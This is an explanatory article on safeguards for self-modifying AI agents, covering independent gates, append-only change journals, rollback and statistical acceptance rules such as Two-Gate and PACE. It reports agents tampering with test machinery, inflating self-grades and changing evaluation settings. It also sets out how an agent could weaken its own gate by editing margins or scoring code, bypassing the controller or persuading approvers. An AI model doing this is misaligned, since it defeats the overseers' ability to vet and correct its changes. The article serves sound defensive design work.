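# Gated self-modification in AI agents: independent checks before a learned update goes live, and a journal of every change

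## How an agent changes itself, and what a gate and a journal add

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in several steps. It reads a file or web page or runs a command, then uses the result to choose the next step. Many agents start every task in the same condition, but a self-modifying agent uses experience from earlier tasks to change itself, and the changes persist in later tasks. The agent can improve with use, but one bad lesson can also affect everything it does afterwards. Gated self-modification is a way to manage that risk. Each change must pass checks outside the part being changed before it takes effect, and the system permanently records every change.

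### What an agent can change

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe an agent as two parts. One is the language model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The other is a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model. An agent can change any of these. Take an invented agent that answers customers' emails for an online shop:

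- It can change its weights by training on last month's replies, with the staff's corrections. A light way to do this is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a fixed model to change its behaviour. The model underneath stays as it was, so removing the adapter brings the original back. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a common type.
- It can change its prompts and rules, for instance by adding a standing instruction to ask for the order number before discussing a refund.
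- It can change its code. If the courier's website is often slow, the agent might rewrite its parcel-tracking script so that the script tries again.
- It can change its memory, by noting that a certain courier does not deliver on Saturdays.

The live state is everything of this kind that the agent is running with now.

Changes to weights are the rarest kind of self-modification. In their survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) sorted 108 published methods for agents that write software. Of these, 51 change memory, skills, tools or context, 43 change the code and workflow around the model, and 14 change weights. Many commercial products keep memories between sessions, but none in the survey's catalogue is publicly documented as having an agent that updates its own weights from a customer's code. Such updates are rare partly because they are hard to undo. An operator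 can delete one bad memory, but restoring an earlier copy of the weights discards all later training.

A lasting change carries over to later tasks, unlike a retry within one task. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting work without testing it. A reminder to run the tests on the current submission affects only that submission. If the agent keeps an instruction to run the tests in its prompt, the instruction applies to every later task.

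The lasting change also needs different evidence from the code the agent has just written. Passing tests support that code, but they are much weaker evidence that a general rule drawn from the episode will help elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which an automatic improver sometimes added a permanent safeguard against a violation that had never happened. It did so in 15 of 60 runs where harmless input resembled a familiar rule, and never when there was no resemblance.

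### From proposal to rollback

Suppose the shop's agent is running with adapter version 7. Staff have corrected a batch of its replies about returned goods, and the agent has trained version 8 on the corrected replies. Version 7 is the incumbent, the live version that the system compares any replacement against. Version 8 is a candidate, a proposed change the system has not yet accepted. A careful system takes the candidate through seven steps, and different parties have authority at different points.

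1. The agent proposes version 8. It can have a free hand here, because a proposal changes nothing by itself.
2. The system stores version 8 apart from the live files. The agent may add files to this area, but it has no permission to overwrite version 7 or to use version 8 with real customers.
3. An evaluator tests version 8. Each test that version 8 has to pass is a gate: a check, outside the part that would change, that a candidate must pass. The people who run the evaluator choose the tests and the pass marks, and the agent can edit neither.
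4. A controller promotes version 8, which means making it part of the live state. The controller is a small program with sole permission to choose which adapter the agent loads. For risky changes it may also need a person's approval.
5. The controller records the promotion in the journal. It can add entries but cannot alter old ones.
6. Monitoring software watches version 8 at work. It can raise an alarm or pause the agent.
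7. If version 8 does badly, the operator orders a rollback, which returns the live state to an earlier recorded version. Here that is version 7. The agent has no veto.

Pu and colleagues use the term "control boundary" for the division of powers to propose, approve, implement, interrupt and revoke changes. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, give a reason to treat a good score and permission separately. A score is evidence that a change was useful on the cases tried, but it does not authorise wider use. For example, Version 8 might please more customers because it promises refunds that the shop's policy forbids. In the paper's model, a system can commit a selected update, revise it, ignore it or quarantine it.

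According to Zhou and colleagues, existing products involve the user at different points. Google's coding agent Gemini CLI drafts new memories and skills from past sessions but applies them only with the user's approval. Anthropic's Claude Code writes its memories directly and lets the user inspect and edit them afterwards. GitHub Copilot rechecks a remembered fact about a project before using it, and drops entries that go unused. Prime Intellect's Prime Agent shows users a history of updates and lets them roll back. The right amount of checking depends on how far a mistake could spread. A wrong fact about one project does limited damage, while a faulty change to the code that runs every task affects all of them.

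The evaluator also needs a held-out set, which is a collection of test examples that nobody used to produce the candidate. If version 8 is tested on a customer's question it was trained on, it may answer well only because it remembers the answer. Zhou and colleagues recommend three separate collections for building updates, choosing among them, and making the final measurement. With 1,000 corrected replies, the shop might train on 800, use 100 to choose between several attempts at version 8, and save the last 100 for the final test. The choice needs its own examples because picking the attempt that scores best on the final test would fit version 8 to that test.

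Good evidence supports keeping the evaluator out of the agent's reach. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments in which agents gave their own changes near-perfect grades while performance on sealed tests was low or fell. An outside check that accepted or rejected each change improved results across six models. They also cite an audit of real self-improvement runs, which found that agents had tampered with the test machinery and that some of those edits remained in the ancestry of the best version.

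### What the journal is for

The journal records proposals, gate results, promotions and reversals. It is append-only, which means that software can add entries but cannot change or delete earlier ones. The entry for version 8 might give the time, the version it replaces, the data used to produce it, its test scores, the approver's name, and a cryptographic hash of the adapter file.

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny edit almost certainly gives a different one. If the formula is sound, nobody can in practice construct a different file with the same hash. Before loading version 8, the controller can recompute the file's hash and compare it with the one in the journal. A match shows that this is the file that was tested.

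That comparison guards against a problem Pu and colleagues describe, in which the running system differs from the one reviewers approved. The record has to cover every part of the live state that affects behaviour, not just the adapter, because an agent's behaviour can drift when its library of saved skills changes, even if the model stays fixed.

Operators keep a journal for audit, so that an outsider can check whether version 8 passed its gates before it went live and who let it through. They also keep it for rollback, because an operator who wants to return to version 7 needs to know exactly what it consisted of. Rollback has limits even with a perfect record. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring a robot's software does not repair an object the robot has damaged. Similarly, returning to version 7 does not recover a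 refund that version 8 has paid.

The third purpose is to explain behaviour that shows up later. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites another. Researchers planted tasks with faulty security certificates in the system's benchmark, and the rewriting agent added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. It would be hard to trace this behaviour to its source from the latest version alone. With a journal, an investigator can find the change that introduced it and list the versions that descend from that change.

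Detailed records can contain private data, so the operator has to restrict who reads them. They are also reliable only while they match the live state, and a crash between promoting version 8 and recording the promotion can cause a mismatch.

### From proof to testing

Strict rules for self-modification are older than language models. Ren and colleagues trace them to work in the 1990s by Jürgen Schmidhuber and others on the success-story algorithm. This algorithm, an early form of rollback, undid a learning program's changes to itself when they did not lead to a lasting increase in its rate of reward.

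Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a much stricter rule: the machine may rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. It also holds formal statements about its hardware, its own code and its surroundings, and a measure of success called utility. In the typical case, utility is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

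$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, $T$ is the end of the machine's life, and $E$ is the expected value. The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than keeping the current code. Keeping the current code includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof must also show that waiting is no better. Once the machine has such a proof, it may replace any part of itself, including the proof searcher.

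The rule's weakness is that it excludes too many changes. Schmidhuber notes that the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it lacks the time and memory. For agents built on language models, that means almost every improvement. An extra testing tool, for example, may help a coding agent in one setup and confuse it in another, and nobody can prove beforehand which it will do.

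In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced proof with testing. Their system started from one simple coding agent built on a fixed language model. In each of 80 rounds, it picked an agent from an archive, had that agent modify its own code, and tested the result. Testing took a lot of resources, so the system did it in stages. Each new agent first tried 10 tasks, and those that could still edit code tried 50 more. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, an agent that solved over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranked in the archive's top two was then tested on a total of 200. The starting agent scored 20% on SWE-bench, and the best agent scored 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that the search had not used, they scored 14.2% and 28.9%. Newer models are now far better than the ones used in these tests, but the switch from proof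 to testing has lasted.

The archive's entry rule was much looser than a gate for live use. An agent got in if its code ran and it could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. This was deliberate, because the best agent's ancestry included two drops in score. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, later found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so their search judged agents by their descendants' results. Accepting worse agents makes sense in a search that nobody depends on. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated environments, kept the full ancestry for review and rollback, and did not deploy the resulting agents. A team with one live agent has less reason to accept a worse version in the hope that a later one will be better.

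In theory, the Gödel machine could safely change its own acceptance rule, because that change also needed a proof. A test score doesn't give this protection, because an agent that can rewrite its test can raise its score without improving.

### Acceptance rules in 2026

Recent systems mostly rely on tests. Of the 108 methods that Zhou and colleagues surveyed, 75 of them from 2026, 99 use the results of running code to build or select their updates. 43 use another model's judgement, and only 5 use human judgement. The counts overlap because a method can use several kinds of evidence. Zhou and colleagues also describe gates that decide whether an update goes live, based on automatic checks, a user's approval, an organisation's policy, or some mixture.

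A rule in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) shows how such a mixture can look. It accepts a new version $A'$ in place of the incumbent $A$ only if the gain on held-out data reaches a set margin $\tau_p$:

$$\text{Perf}(A') - \text{Perf}(A) \geq \tau_p$$

The new version must also reach a minimum safety score, and its estimated risk may exceed the current version's only by a set amount. Any new permissions must be on an approved list. The new version's origins must be fully documented, and a rollback must be ready. The new version cannot change the thresholds or the tests. Suppose that version 7 answers 81 of 100 held-out questions correctly, version 8 answers 86, and the required margin is three points. Version 8 improves by enough, but if it comes bundled with a tool that reads payment records, and that permission is not on the list, the rule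 still rejects it.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) reports results from a gate of this general kind. The gate rejects updates that tie with the current version as well as those that do worse, and it does not rely on a stale set of tests alone. A small model improving itself under this gate went from 20% to 70% accuracy on held-out questions. In the same run, the gate rejected one candidate that had only become more confident and another that had become less accurate. The developers also checked the gate's logic against all 72 possible combinations of inputs. This is strong evidence that the gate follows its rules, but it cannot show that the tests measure the right thing.

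No gate can be perfect in general. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no program that always finishes can accept every change that is an improvement and reject every change that is not. Allowing the gate to make random choices, with a limit on its error rate, does not help. Weaker guarantees are possible if the gate runs a limited test on a known, finite list of proposals. They apply only to the score on that test, and a series of accepted changes can raise this score while true performance falls. The designer therefore has to decide how much evidence of a gain is enough. The Two-Gate rule does this with a required margin and a limit on how complex the agent may become.

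## The Two-Gate rule: a validation margin and a capacity limit

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proposes the Two-Gate rule for agents that use limited data to decide how to change themselves. The first gate requires a candidate to beat the current version by a margin on held-out examples. The second limits how flexible the agent may become. If the data meet certain conditions, with high probability every change that passes both gates is a real improvement. A revised version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, corrects a mistake in the theory and leaves out the results of the original experiment.

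### Risk, capacity and learnability

Suppose the shop's agent has to decide whether each email asks for a refund. A hypothesis, $h$, is a rule that answers that question for every possible email. Its risk, $R(h)$, is the share of all future emails it would get wrong. Nobody can measure the risk directly, so the shop measures the error rate on a sample. The validation set is the held-out sample the shop uses to decide whether a candidate passes, and $\hat{R}_V(h)$ is the error rate on it.

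A hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses a learner can choose from. Ordinary training picks one hypothesis from the class, but a self-modifying agent can also change the class. Wang and colleagues give the example of a learner that sorts the numbers between −1 and 1 into two groups by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 can split the range at one point, and one of degree 5 can split it at up to five, so each increase in degree lets the learner fit patterns it could not fit before.

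The VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) measures this flexibility, or capacity, as the largest number of examples on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Degree-1 polynomials can produce all four patterns on two numbers but not yes, no, yes on three numbers in increasing order, so their VC dimension is 2. For polynomials of degree $d$, it is $d+1$. A class that can produce every pattern on the training examples will fit them perfectly even if the answers are random, so its perfect fit is no evidence of learning.

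A class is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if some learning method can almost always find a hypothesis whose risk is close to the lowest in the class. The user decides what counts as "almost always" and "close", and for any such choice, some finite number of examples must be enough, whatever the distribution of the data. For yes-or-no questions, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and a larger VC dimension requires more examples.

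### The two gates and the proof

The agent trains on $m$ examples. Before anyone looks at the validation data, the operator chooses a family of hypotheses, $\mathcal{G}$, whose VC dimension is at most $K$. This limit may rise as the agent collects more training data. A candidate $h_{\text{new}}$, which the agent has picked from a class $H_{\text{new}}$, replaces the incumbent $h_{\text{old}}$ only if both of these conditions hold:

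$$\hat{R}_V(h_{\text{new}}) \leq \hat{R}_V(h_{\text{old}}) - (2\varepsilon + \tau)$$

$$H_{\text{new}} \subseteq \mathcal{G}, \qquad \text{VC}(\mathcal{G}) \leq K$$

The margin $\tau$ is the real improvement that the operator wants from each change. The other term, $\varepsilon$, is an allowance for luck in the draw of validation examples. It has to be large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the validation error of every hypothesis in the family lies within $\varepsilon$ of its true risk. With $n$ validation examples, standard theory gives

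$$\varepsilon = c\sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $c$ is a constant that the paper does not specify.

The allowance counts twice because luck can affect both measurements. The candidate's validation error may be too low by as much as $\varepsilon$, and the incumbent's may be too high by the same amount. A measured gain of $2\varepsilon + \tau$ therefore leaves a real gain of at least $\tau$:

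$$R(h_{\text{new}}) \leq \hat{R}_V(h_{\text{new}}) + \varepsilon \leq \hat{R}_V(h_{\text{old}}) - \varepsilon - \tau \leq R(h_{\text{old}}) - \tau$$

The incumbent has to belong to the family too, or the last step fails.

The allowance covers the whole family at once, so the system can test any number of candidates on the same validation set, even if one candidate's result influences the next proposal. This works only if the operator chooses the family first. An agent that chose the family after reading the validation answers could include a table of those answers, which would score perfectly on the validation set but might be useless on any other email.

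The proof also limits how many changes can pass. If the agent starts with risk $R(h_0)$ and the lowest risk in the family is $R^*$, the number of accepted changes is at most

$$\frac{R(h_0) - R^*}{\tau}$$

With a starting risk of 0.30, a floor of 0.10 and a margin of 0.01, at most 20 changes can pass.

### What the rule demands in numbers

To see how strict the first gate is, set the constant $c$ to 1, $\delta$ to 0.05 and $\tau$ to 0.01. With a capacity of 10 and 10,000 validation examples,

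$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{10 + \ln 20}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.036$$

The candidate's error rate must then fall by $2 \times 0.036 + 0.01$, or about 8.2 percentage points. Other choices give very different results:

| Capacity $K$ | Validation examples $n$ | Allowance $\varepsilon$ | Gain a candidate needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.36 | 73 points |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.036 | 8.2 points |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.0036 | 1.7 points |
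| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.32 | 64 points |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10 | more than 100 points, so nothing can pass |

In the earlier example, version 8's five-point gain on 100 held-out questions would fall far short of the gain required here. Even with a capacity of 10, the shop would need about 32,500 validation examples for a five-point gain to pass. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain on SWE-bench would also fail, because the required gain with 200 test tasks is 52 points.

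An adapter can have millions of weights, and Wang and colleagues suggest estimating a network's capacity from a quantity that grows slightly faster than its number of weights. At a capacity of one million, $\varepsilon$ is about 10. An error rate can't be wrong by more than 1, so the bound gives no information. Bringing $\varepsilon$ back down to 0.036 would take about 770 million validation examples. The paper describes the gate's checks as fast enough to run in real time, but for an agent each example may be a whole task. At five minutes per task, even 10,000 tasks take more than 800 hours of running time.

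The large allowance also makes the limit of 20 changes generous. If the system tests every candidate on the same 10,000 examples, each accepted change has to lower the validation error by 0.082. That error starts no higher than 0.336 and cannot fall below 0.064, so at most three changes can pass.

Wang and colleagues' proof does not support their further claim that the agent's final hypothesis comes close to the best one in the whole family, with a gap that shrinks as the training set grows. The proof assumes a learner that picks the hypothesis with the lowest training error in its current class, and the resulting guarantee covers only that class. The gate protects against false promotions but also rejects many real improvements. An agent that starts at a risk of 0.30 and never gets a change through the gate stays at 0.30, even if the family contains a hypothesis with a risk of 0.10.

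### Why capacity needs a limit, and a correction

The second gate rests on a boundary theorem by Wang and colleagues. It concerns the policy-reachable envelope, which is the union of all hypothesis classes the agent could reach by following its own rule for accepting changes. The theorem states that the agent keeps a PAC guarantee that holds for every data distribution if and only if the envelope has a finite VC dimension. If the dimension is finite, one sample size is enough for every class the agent could reach. If it is infinite, the agent may reach a class too flexible for its data, however much data it has.

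An agent can get into this position through changes that each look sensible. The paper considers an agent that accepts a change when it can prove that its utility will rise immediately, which makes it somewhat like the Gödel machine, though that machine doesn't count only the immediate rise. The utility increases when the agent fits its current data better, and it includes a bonus for greater capacity. If some available change always raises the VC dimension by at least one and fits the current data perfectly, the agent will keep accepting such changes without end. The proof relies heavily on the capacity bonus, since an agent whose utility penalized complexity would reject many of these changes. The result is a warning about agents that treat more capacity as good in itself, and it does not show that every self-improving agent will behave this way.

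The first version of the paper required only that each class the agent could reach have a VC dimension of at most $K$, which is not enough. Suppose each class contains a single hypothesis, which answers yes to the emails on a particular finite list and no to all others. A single hypothesis gives only one answer to any email, so each class has a VC dimension of 0. The union of the classes for all finite lists contains a hypothesis that matches any pattern of answers on any finite set of emails, so its VC dimension is infinite if there is no limit on the number of possible emails. An agent that moves between these classes can therefore memorise the answers for any finite set of emails, even though each class passes the check separately.

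The revised paper states the theorem for the union and warns that limiting each class does not limit all of them together. The correction is incomplete, because the conclusion and several of the proofs still refer to the largest VC dimension of any single reachable class, and one argument in the appendix still relies on inferring a limit on a union of architectures from a limit on each. A designer should use the stricter version, which limits the union. For example, if the agent can choose which layers of the model to adapt, the family has to cover every combination of layers it could choose, and limiting the size of each adapter is not enough.

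### The experiment in the first version

The first version, titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, included a test on artificial data in which a learner fitted polynomials of increasing degree to noisy yes-or-no answers. Its test loss was 0.409 without the cap and 0.350 with it, so the capped learner made about six fewer errors per hundred examples. The revised paper no longer reports this result, but its appendix still gives the experiment's settings: 150 training examples, 60 validation examples, 1,000 test examples, degrees up to 30, and five runs with different random seeds.

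The experiment flipped 35% of the answers at random, so no method could expect a loss below 0.35, and a learner that reached 0.350 had almost nothing left to gain. It also set the unspecified constant to 0.10, which gives an allowance of about 0.075 with 60 validation examples and a capacity limit of 31. With a constant of 1, the allowance would be 0.75 and no candidate could have passed. The experiment therefore tested a much looser gate than the one in the worked example.

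The difference is also hard to attribute to the cap, because the "destructive" comparison policy described in the appendix lacks both the cap and the validation gate. It accepts any larger model if the training loss does not rise. The cap may also have excluded few candidates or none, since its limit of 31 is the VC dimension of a degree-30 polynomial in one variable. The experiment shows that careless growth can hurt a small learner with little data, but it offers little evidence about language-model agents.

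### How far the assumptions hold

The proofs assume that training and validation examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Customer emails don't meet either condition. A courier strike can produce hundreds of nearly identical complaints, and 10,000 such emails hold much less information than 10,000 independent ones. The mix of questions changes before Christmas, and the agent's own replies affect what customers write next. Wang and colleagues state this assumption openly and present their theorem as a baseline for more realistic work. Until someone does that work, the guarantee applies to the shop only as far as next month's emails resemble the validation set.

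Another objection comes from the success of large neural networks. By the standards of VC theory they have far too many weights for their training data, yet they often do well on new examples. A common explanation is implicit regularisation, a tendency of the training process to settle on simple solutions. The authors accept that a single large network may do well for this reason. They reply that an agent which keeps expanding its capacity accumulates risk with every change, and that implicit regularisation cannot reliably make up for this. The reply is plausible, but they offer no proof or experiment showing that the risk accumulates in practice. The theorem shows that a worst-case guarantee disappears when capacity has no limit, but an agent without that guarantee may still work well on the data it meets.

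The most practical difficulty is measuring capacity. For a change of prompt to a fixed model, counting the possible prompts gives an upper bound. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a 500-token prompt allows at most $100{,}000^{500}$ different hypotheses, and the VC dimension cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of that number, about 8,300. With 10,000 validation examples, this bound gives an allowance of 0.91, which is too large to be useful. Nobody has a good measure for an agent that runs code and searches the web. Wang and colleagues describe this as the main open problem, and add that limiting each part of the agent separately will not solve it, because parts that are simple on their own can be very flexible together. For example, a small memory and a code interpreter can let an agent store and run any program that fits.

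A system can avoid the capacity term by settling on its candidates before it draws the validation data. Suppose the shop has finished training version 8 and then collects 10,000 fresh examples to compare it with version 7. The allowance now has to cover only two hypotheses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/0.05)}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.015$$

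The required gain is then about 4 points, so a 5-point gain passes regardless of how many weights the adapter has. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) applies a similar idea to lessons that an agent draws from experience. In its analysis, each round has a finite list of candidate lessons, which are tested on fresh examples. Some examples are used to check whether a lesson carries over to its intended tasks, some to try to refute it, and others to detect damage to existing abilities.

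This approach needs fresh data for every round of decisions, although sequential tests can reduce the amount needed by allowing repeated looks at the data. It also lacks the second gate's protection for future learning. Fresh examples can reveal that a candidate has memorised its training data, but they don't stop the agent from becoming so flexible that all its later candidates do the same.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, also manage without a capacity limit. They too call their rule Two-Gate, but it checks different things. It is for agents that change their prompts, tools and code while the language model stays fixed. One gate requires enough improvement on tasks that the incumbent fails. The other limits the average change, up or down, on tasks that the incumbent handles well. If the incumbent fails a share $Z$ of its tasks,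 the improvement on those tasks adds $L$ to the overall score, and the average change on the rest is at most $d$, then

$$\text{overall gain} \geq L - (1-Z)\,d$$

Suppose the agent fails 30% of its tasks and a candidate raises the average score on these by 10 points. This adds 3 points to the overall score. If the average change on the other tasks is at most 2 points, any losses there lower the overall score by at most 1.4 points, so the net gain is at least 1.6 points. The full rule also subtracts allowances for measurement error.

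This rule stops working when the agent is already very good. If only 1% of tasks fail, a candidate can gain at most 1 point, while the rule assumes a possible loss of nearly 2 points on the other 99%, so no candidate can pass. Cai and colleagues therefore offer a second rule, based on each candidate's measured losses on the tasks that went well, which allows the agent to keep improving. They also require new reference data after each adoption, because the new agent fails different tasks from the old one. If the mix of tasks changes over time, their bound subtracts the total amount of change, so a long period of drift can reduce the guaranteed gain to zero.

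### Who can change the gate

All of these guarantees depend on gate integrity, meaning that the agent cannot weaken its own gate. In the example with 10,000 validation examples and a required gain of 8.2 points, if the agent changes the margin $\tau$ from 0.01 to −0.10, the gate will accept a candidate whose validation error is 2.8 points higher than the incumbent's. The true risk may then rise by as much as 10 points with each change. The agent could get a similar result by altering the validation answers or the scoring program, or by skipping the gate and loading a new adapter directly. According to OpenAI, some of its agents did change evaluation settings in July 2026.

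Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that a gate is a safety measure only if it cannot be changed, something outside the agent enforces it, the hardware or runtime system protects it, or changes to it have to pass the same test as any other change.

A proposal that only lowered the margin would fail the Two-Gate rule because it would not reduce the validation error. But an agent could combine the lower margin with a better adapter, and the proposal might pass because of the adapter. The validation score does not measure whether the new margin is acceptable, so changes to the gate need a separate decision, preferably by someone who does not benefit from a looser gate.

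An outside gate also needs guarding, because it runs on a computer and someone holds the password. If the agent can find the password, or can persuade the person who approves changes, the gate is still within its reach. Adding another guard moves the weak point to the new guard, so at some level the operator has to rely on people and permissions that no further check protects. Wang and colleagues list several measures, including outside approval, hardware limits, sandboxes for proposed changes and cryptographic logs, and acknowledge that each has limits. A cryptographic log, for instance, can reveal that someone changed the margin, but it cannot prevent the change.

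Even a well-protected gate can approve an agent that is harder to correct later. The capacity gate sets only an upper limit, so an agent that becomes too rigid to learn from its mistakes will pass it. The same authors also propose a lower limit. Before promotion, the system would train a copy of the candidate on a fixed batch of corrections and measure how well the copy handles similar cases that were not in the batch. A candidate that learns too little from the corrections would fail. They also suggest reserving part of the agent's capacity for corrections. The shop, for example, might train one section of the adapter only on staff corrections. They concede that this may reduce performance somewhat, but argue that high-stakes systems should accept a limited loss.

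Their evidence for the underlying problem is a small experiment on artificial data, which they describe as a toy. They trained one learner for a fixed budget of steps and another well beyond it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the gap between test loss and training loss was 0.030 for the first and 0.058 for the second. When both learners then received the same corrections, accuracy on new correction examples improved by 0.50 and 0.44 points respectively. Both differences are smaller than the spread reported around each figure, so the experiment illustrates the idea but doesn't establish it.

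## Many tests on the same data: PACE and SEA

The Two-Gate rule requires a margin so large that few agents could meet it. Most systems use a simpler rule called greedy acceptance. They test both versions on the same held-out examples and promote the candidate if it scores higher. *OmniHarness-RSI* (2026), which improves the prompts and code around a model, accepts changes this way. The rule is reasonable for a single comparison, but a self-modifying agent may apply it hundreds of times, and each use gives a useless candidate another chance to be promoted by luck.

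### How lucky scores add up

Suppose the shop's agent proposes a new prompt that is neither better nor worse than the current one. On a test of 100 questions, the new prompt changes the outcome on 10. For each of these, one version is right and the other is wrong, and it is a coin toss which. The candidate gets the higher score if it wins at least six of the 10. The chance of a 5–5 tie is 252 in 1,024, or about 24.6%, and the two versions share the remaining probability equally:

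$$P(\text{candidate scores higher}) = \frac{1 - 0.246}{2} \approx 0.38$$

*Masked Erosion* (2026), a study of how acceptance gates let agents lose their safeguards, uses the same formula. If the agent proposes 200 useless prompts of this kind, about 75 will pass. Harmful changes can also pass, because a candidate that loses 60% of the questions it changes still has a 17% chance of winning at least six out of 10.

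Splitting the test in half gives only limited protection against false promotions. *Masked Erosion* analyses a gate that requires a gain on one half and no loss on the other. An unchanged agent can pass this gate up to a third of the time. If the results change on five questions in each half, the chance is 25%, which would mean 50 false promotions from 200 candidates.

The figure of 75 assumes that chance affects each test independently, as happens when the agent's answers vary between runs and the system retests both versions. If the answers never vary and the questions stay the same, every promotion has to raise the score by at least one question, so an agent that starts with 81 correct answers out of 100 can be promoted at most 19 times. Its test score may climb towards 100 without any improvement for customers.

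*SAGE* (2026) calls the tendency to keep lucky edits the Optimizer's Curse. Reusing the test makes this tendency worse if the results also influence the next proposal. The system in *VERSE* (2026) uses validation results both to guide edits and to choose the final version, and the paper warns that validation accuracy can then overstate accuracy on new tasks.

### PACE: a running bet on the candidate

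ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a gate that requires much stronger evidence. PACE stands for Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation. With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. The system runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same question.
2. If both are right or both are wrong, it ignores the question, which gives no evidence about which version is better.
3. The evidence score starts at 1. If only the candidate is right, the system multiplies the score by 1.5. If only the incumbent is right, it multiplies the score by 0.5.
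4. If the score reaches 20, the system promotes the candidate and stops testing.
5. If the questions run out first, the incumbent stays.

A candidate with no losses needs eight straight wins, because seven bring the score to 17.1 and eight to 25.6. Each loss halves the score, so the candidate needs more wins to make up for it:

| Losses | Wins needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 13 |
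| 5 | 16 |
| 10 | 25 |

In the paper's general form, $w$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $\lambda$ is the share of the current score that the system bets on the candidate:

$$E \leftarrow E \times \bigl(1 + \lambda(2w - 1)\bigr), \qquad \text{promote when } E \geq \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The defaults are $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable chance of promoting a given useless candidate.

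The limit holds because a candidate that is no better than the incumbent faces a fair or unfavourable bet. Each changed question has at most an even chance of favouring the candidate, so the average multiplier is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5) = 1$. No rule for when to stop can make such a bet profitable on average, so the average score is at most 1 whenever testing stops. At most 5% of these candidates can therefore reach 20, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 1. This result is known as Ville's inequality.

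A test with this property is called anytime-valid. The system can check the evidence after every question and stop at any point without raising the error rate. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because its error rate is correct only for a number of questions fixed in advance. Checking it after every question and stopping at the first good result produces far more false positives.

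In the earlier example, a useless candidate that changes 10 outcomes can pass only by winning the first eight. The chance of that is 1 in 256, so 200 such candidates would produce an average of 0.8 false promotions instead of 75.

Real improvements must reach the same threshold. Suppose version 8 of the shop's adapter gains five points on 100 questions by winning eight and losing three. Its final score is only 3.2, so version 7 stays unless all eight wins come before the first loss. At the same rate of wins and losses, version 8 would need about 260 questions on average to pass. This is far fewer than the 32,500 that the Two-Gate rule would require even at a capacity of 10, but the guarantee is also narrower.

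### The limits of PACE's guarantee

PACE's guarantee applies to each candidate separately. With a 5% limit, 200 useless candidates could produce up to 10 false promotions on average, so a long run will probably contain some. ZayxShawn acknowledges this limitation.

The proof also assumes that a useless candidate has no more than an even chance of winning each changed question, given the results so far. This assumption can fail when the system reuses its test set. If the agent sees eight questions it got wrong and writes their answers into its prompt, the new prompt could win all eight and pass without being better at anything else. ZayxShawn argues that the strict threshold keeps the problem small in practice, but does not prove it.

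Fresh questions would catch a memorised answer, but they can share a flaw with the old ones. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) reports large gains on ALFWorld, a benchmark of text-based household tasks, and these gains carried over almost fully to held-out tests. But the search, validation and test sets all contained the same artefact, so the held-out score could not reveal the overfitting.

The fixed bet size is another weakness. With multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5, the evidence tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the questions it changes. A candidate that wins 60% is a real improvement, but its evidence tends to shrink as testing continues. It may pass early through a run of wins, but it may also never pass, however many questions are added. A smaller bet, with multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, would let it pass after about 150 changed questions on average. A system can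 also run several bet sizes side by side and average their scores, which keeps the guarantee.

### What the PACE experiments found

ZayxShawn tested PACE on three small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Each agent could change only its system prompt, the standing instructions to the model. A separate language model proposed one edit per round. The gate reused 40 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Another 120 questions served to audit the promotions. A promotion counted as false if accuracy on the audit questions did not rise.

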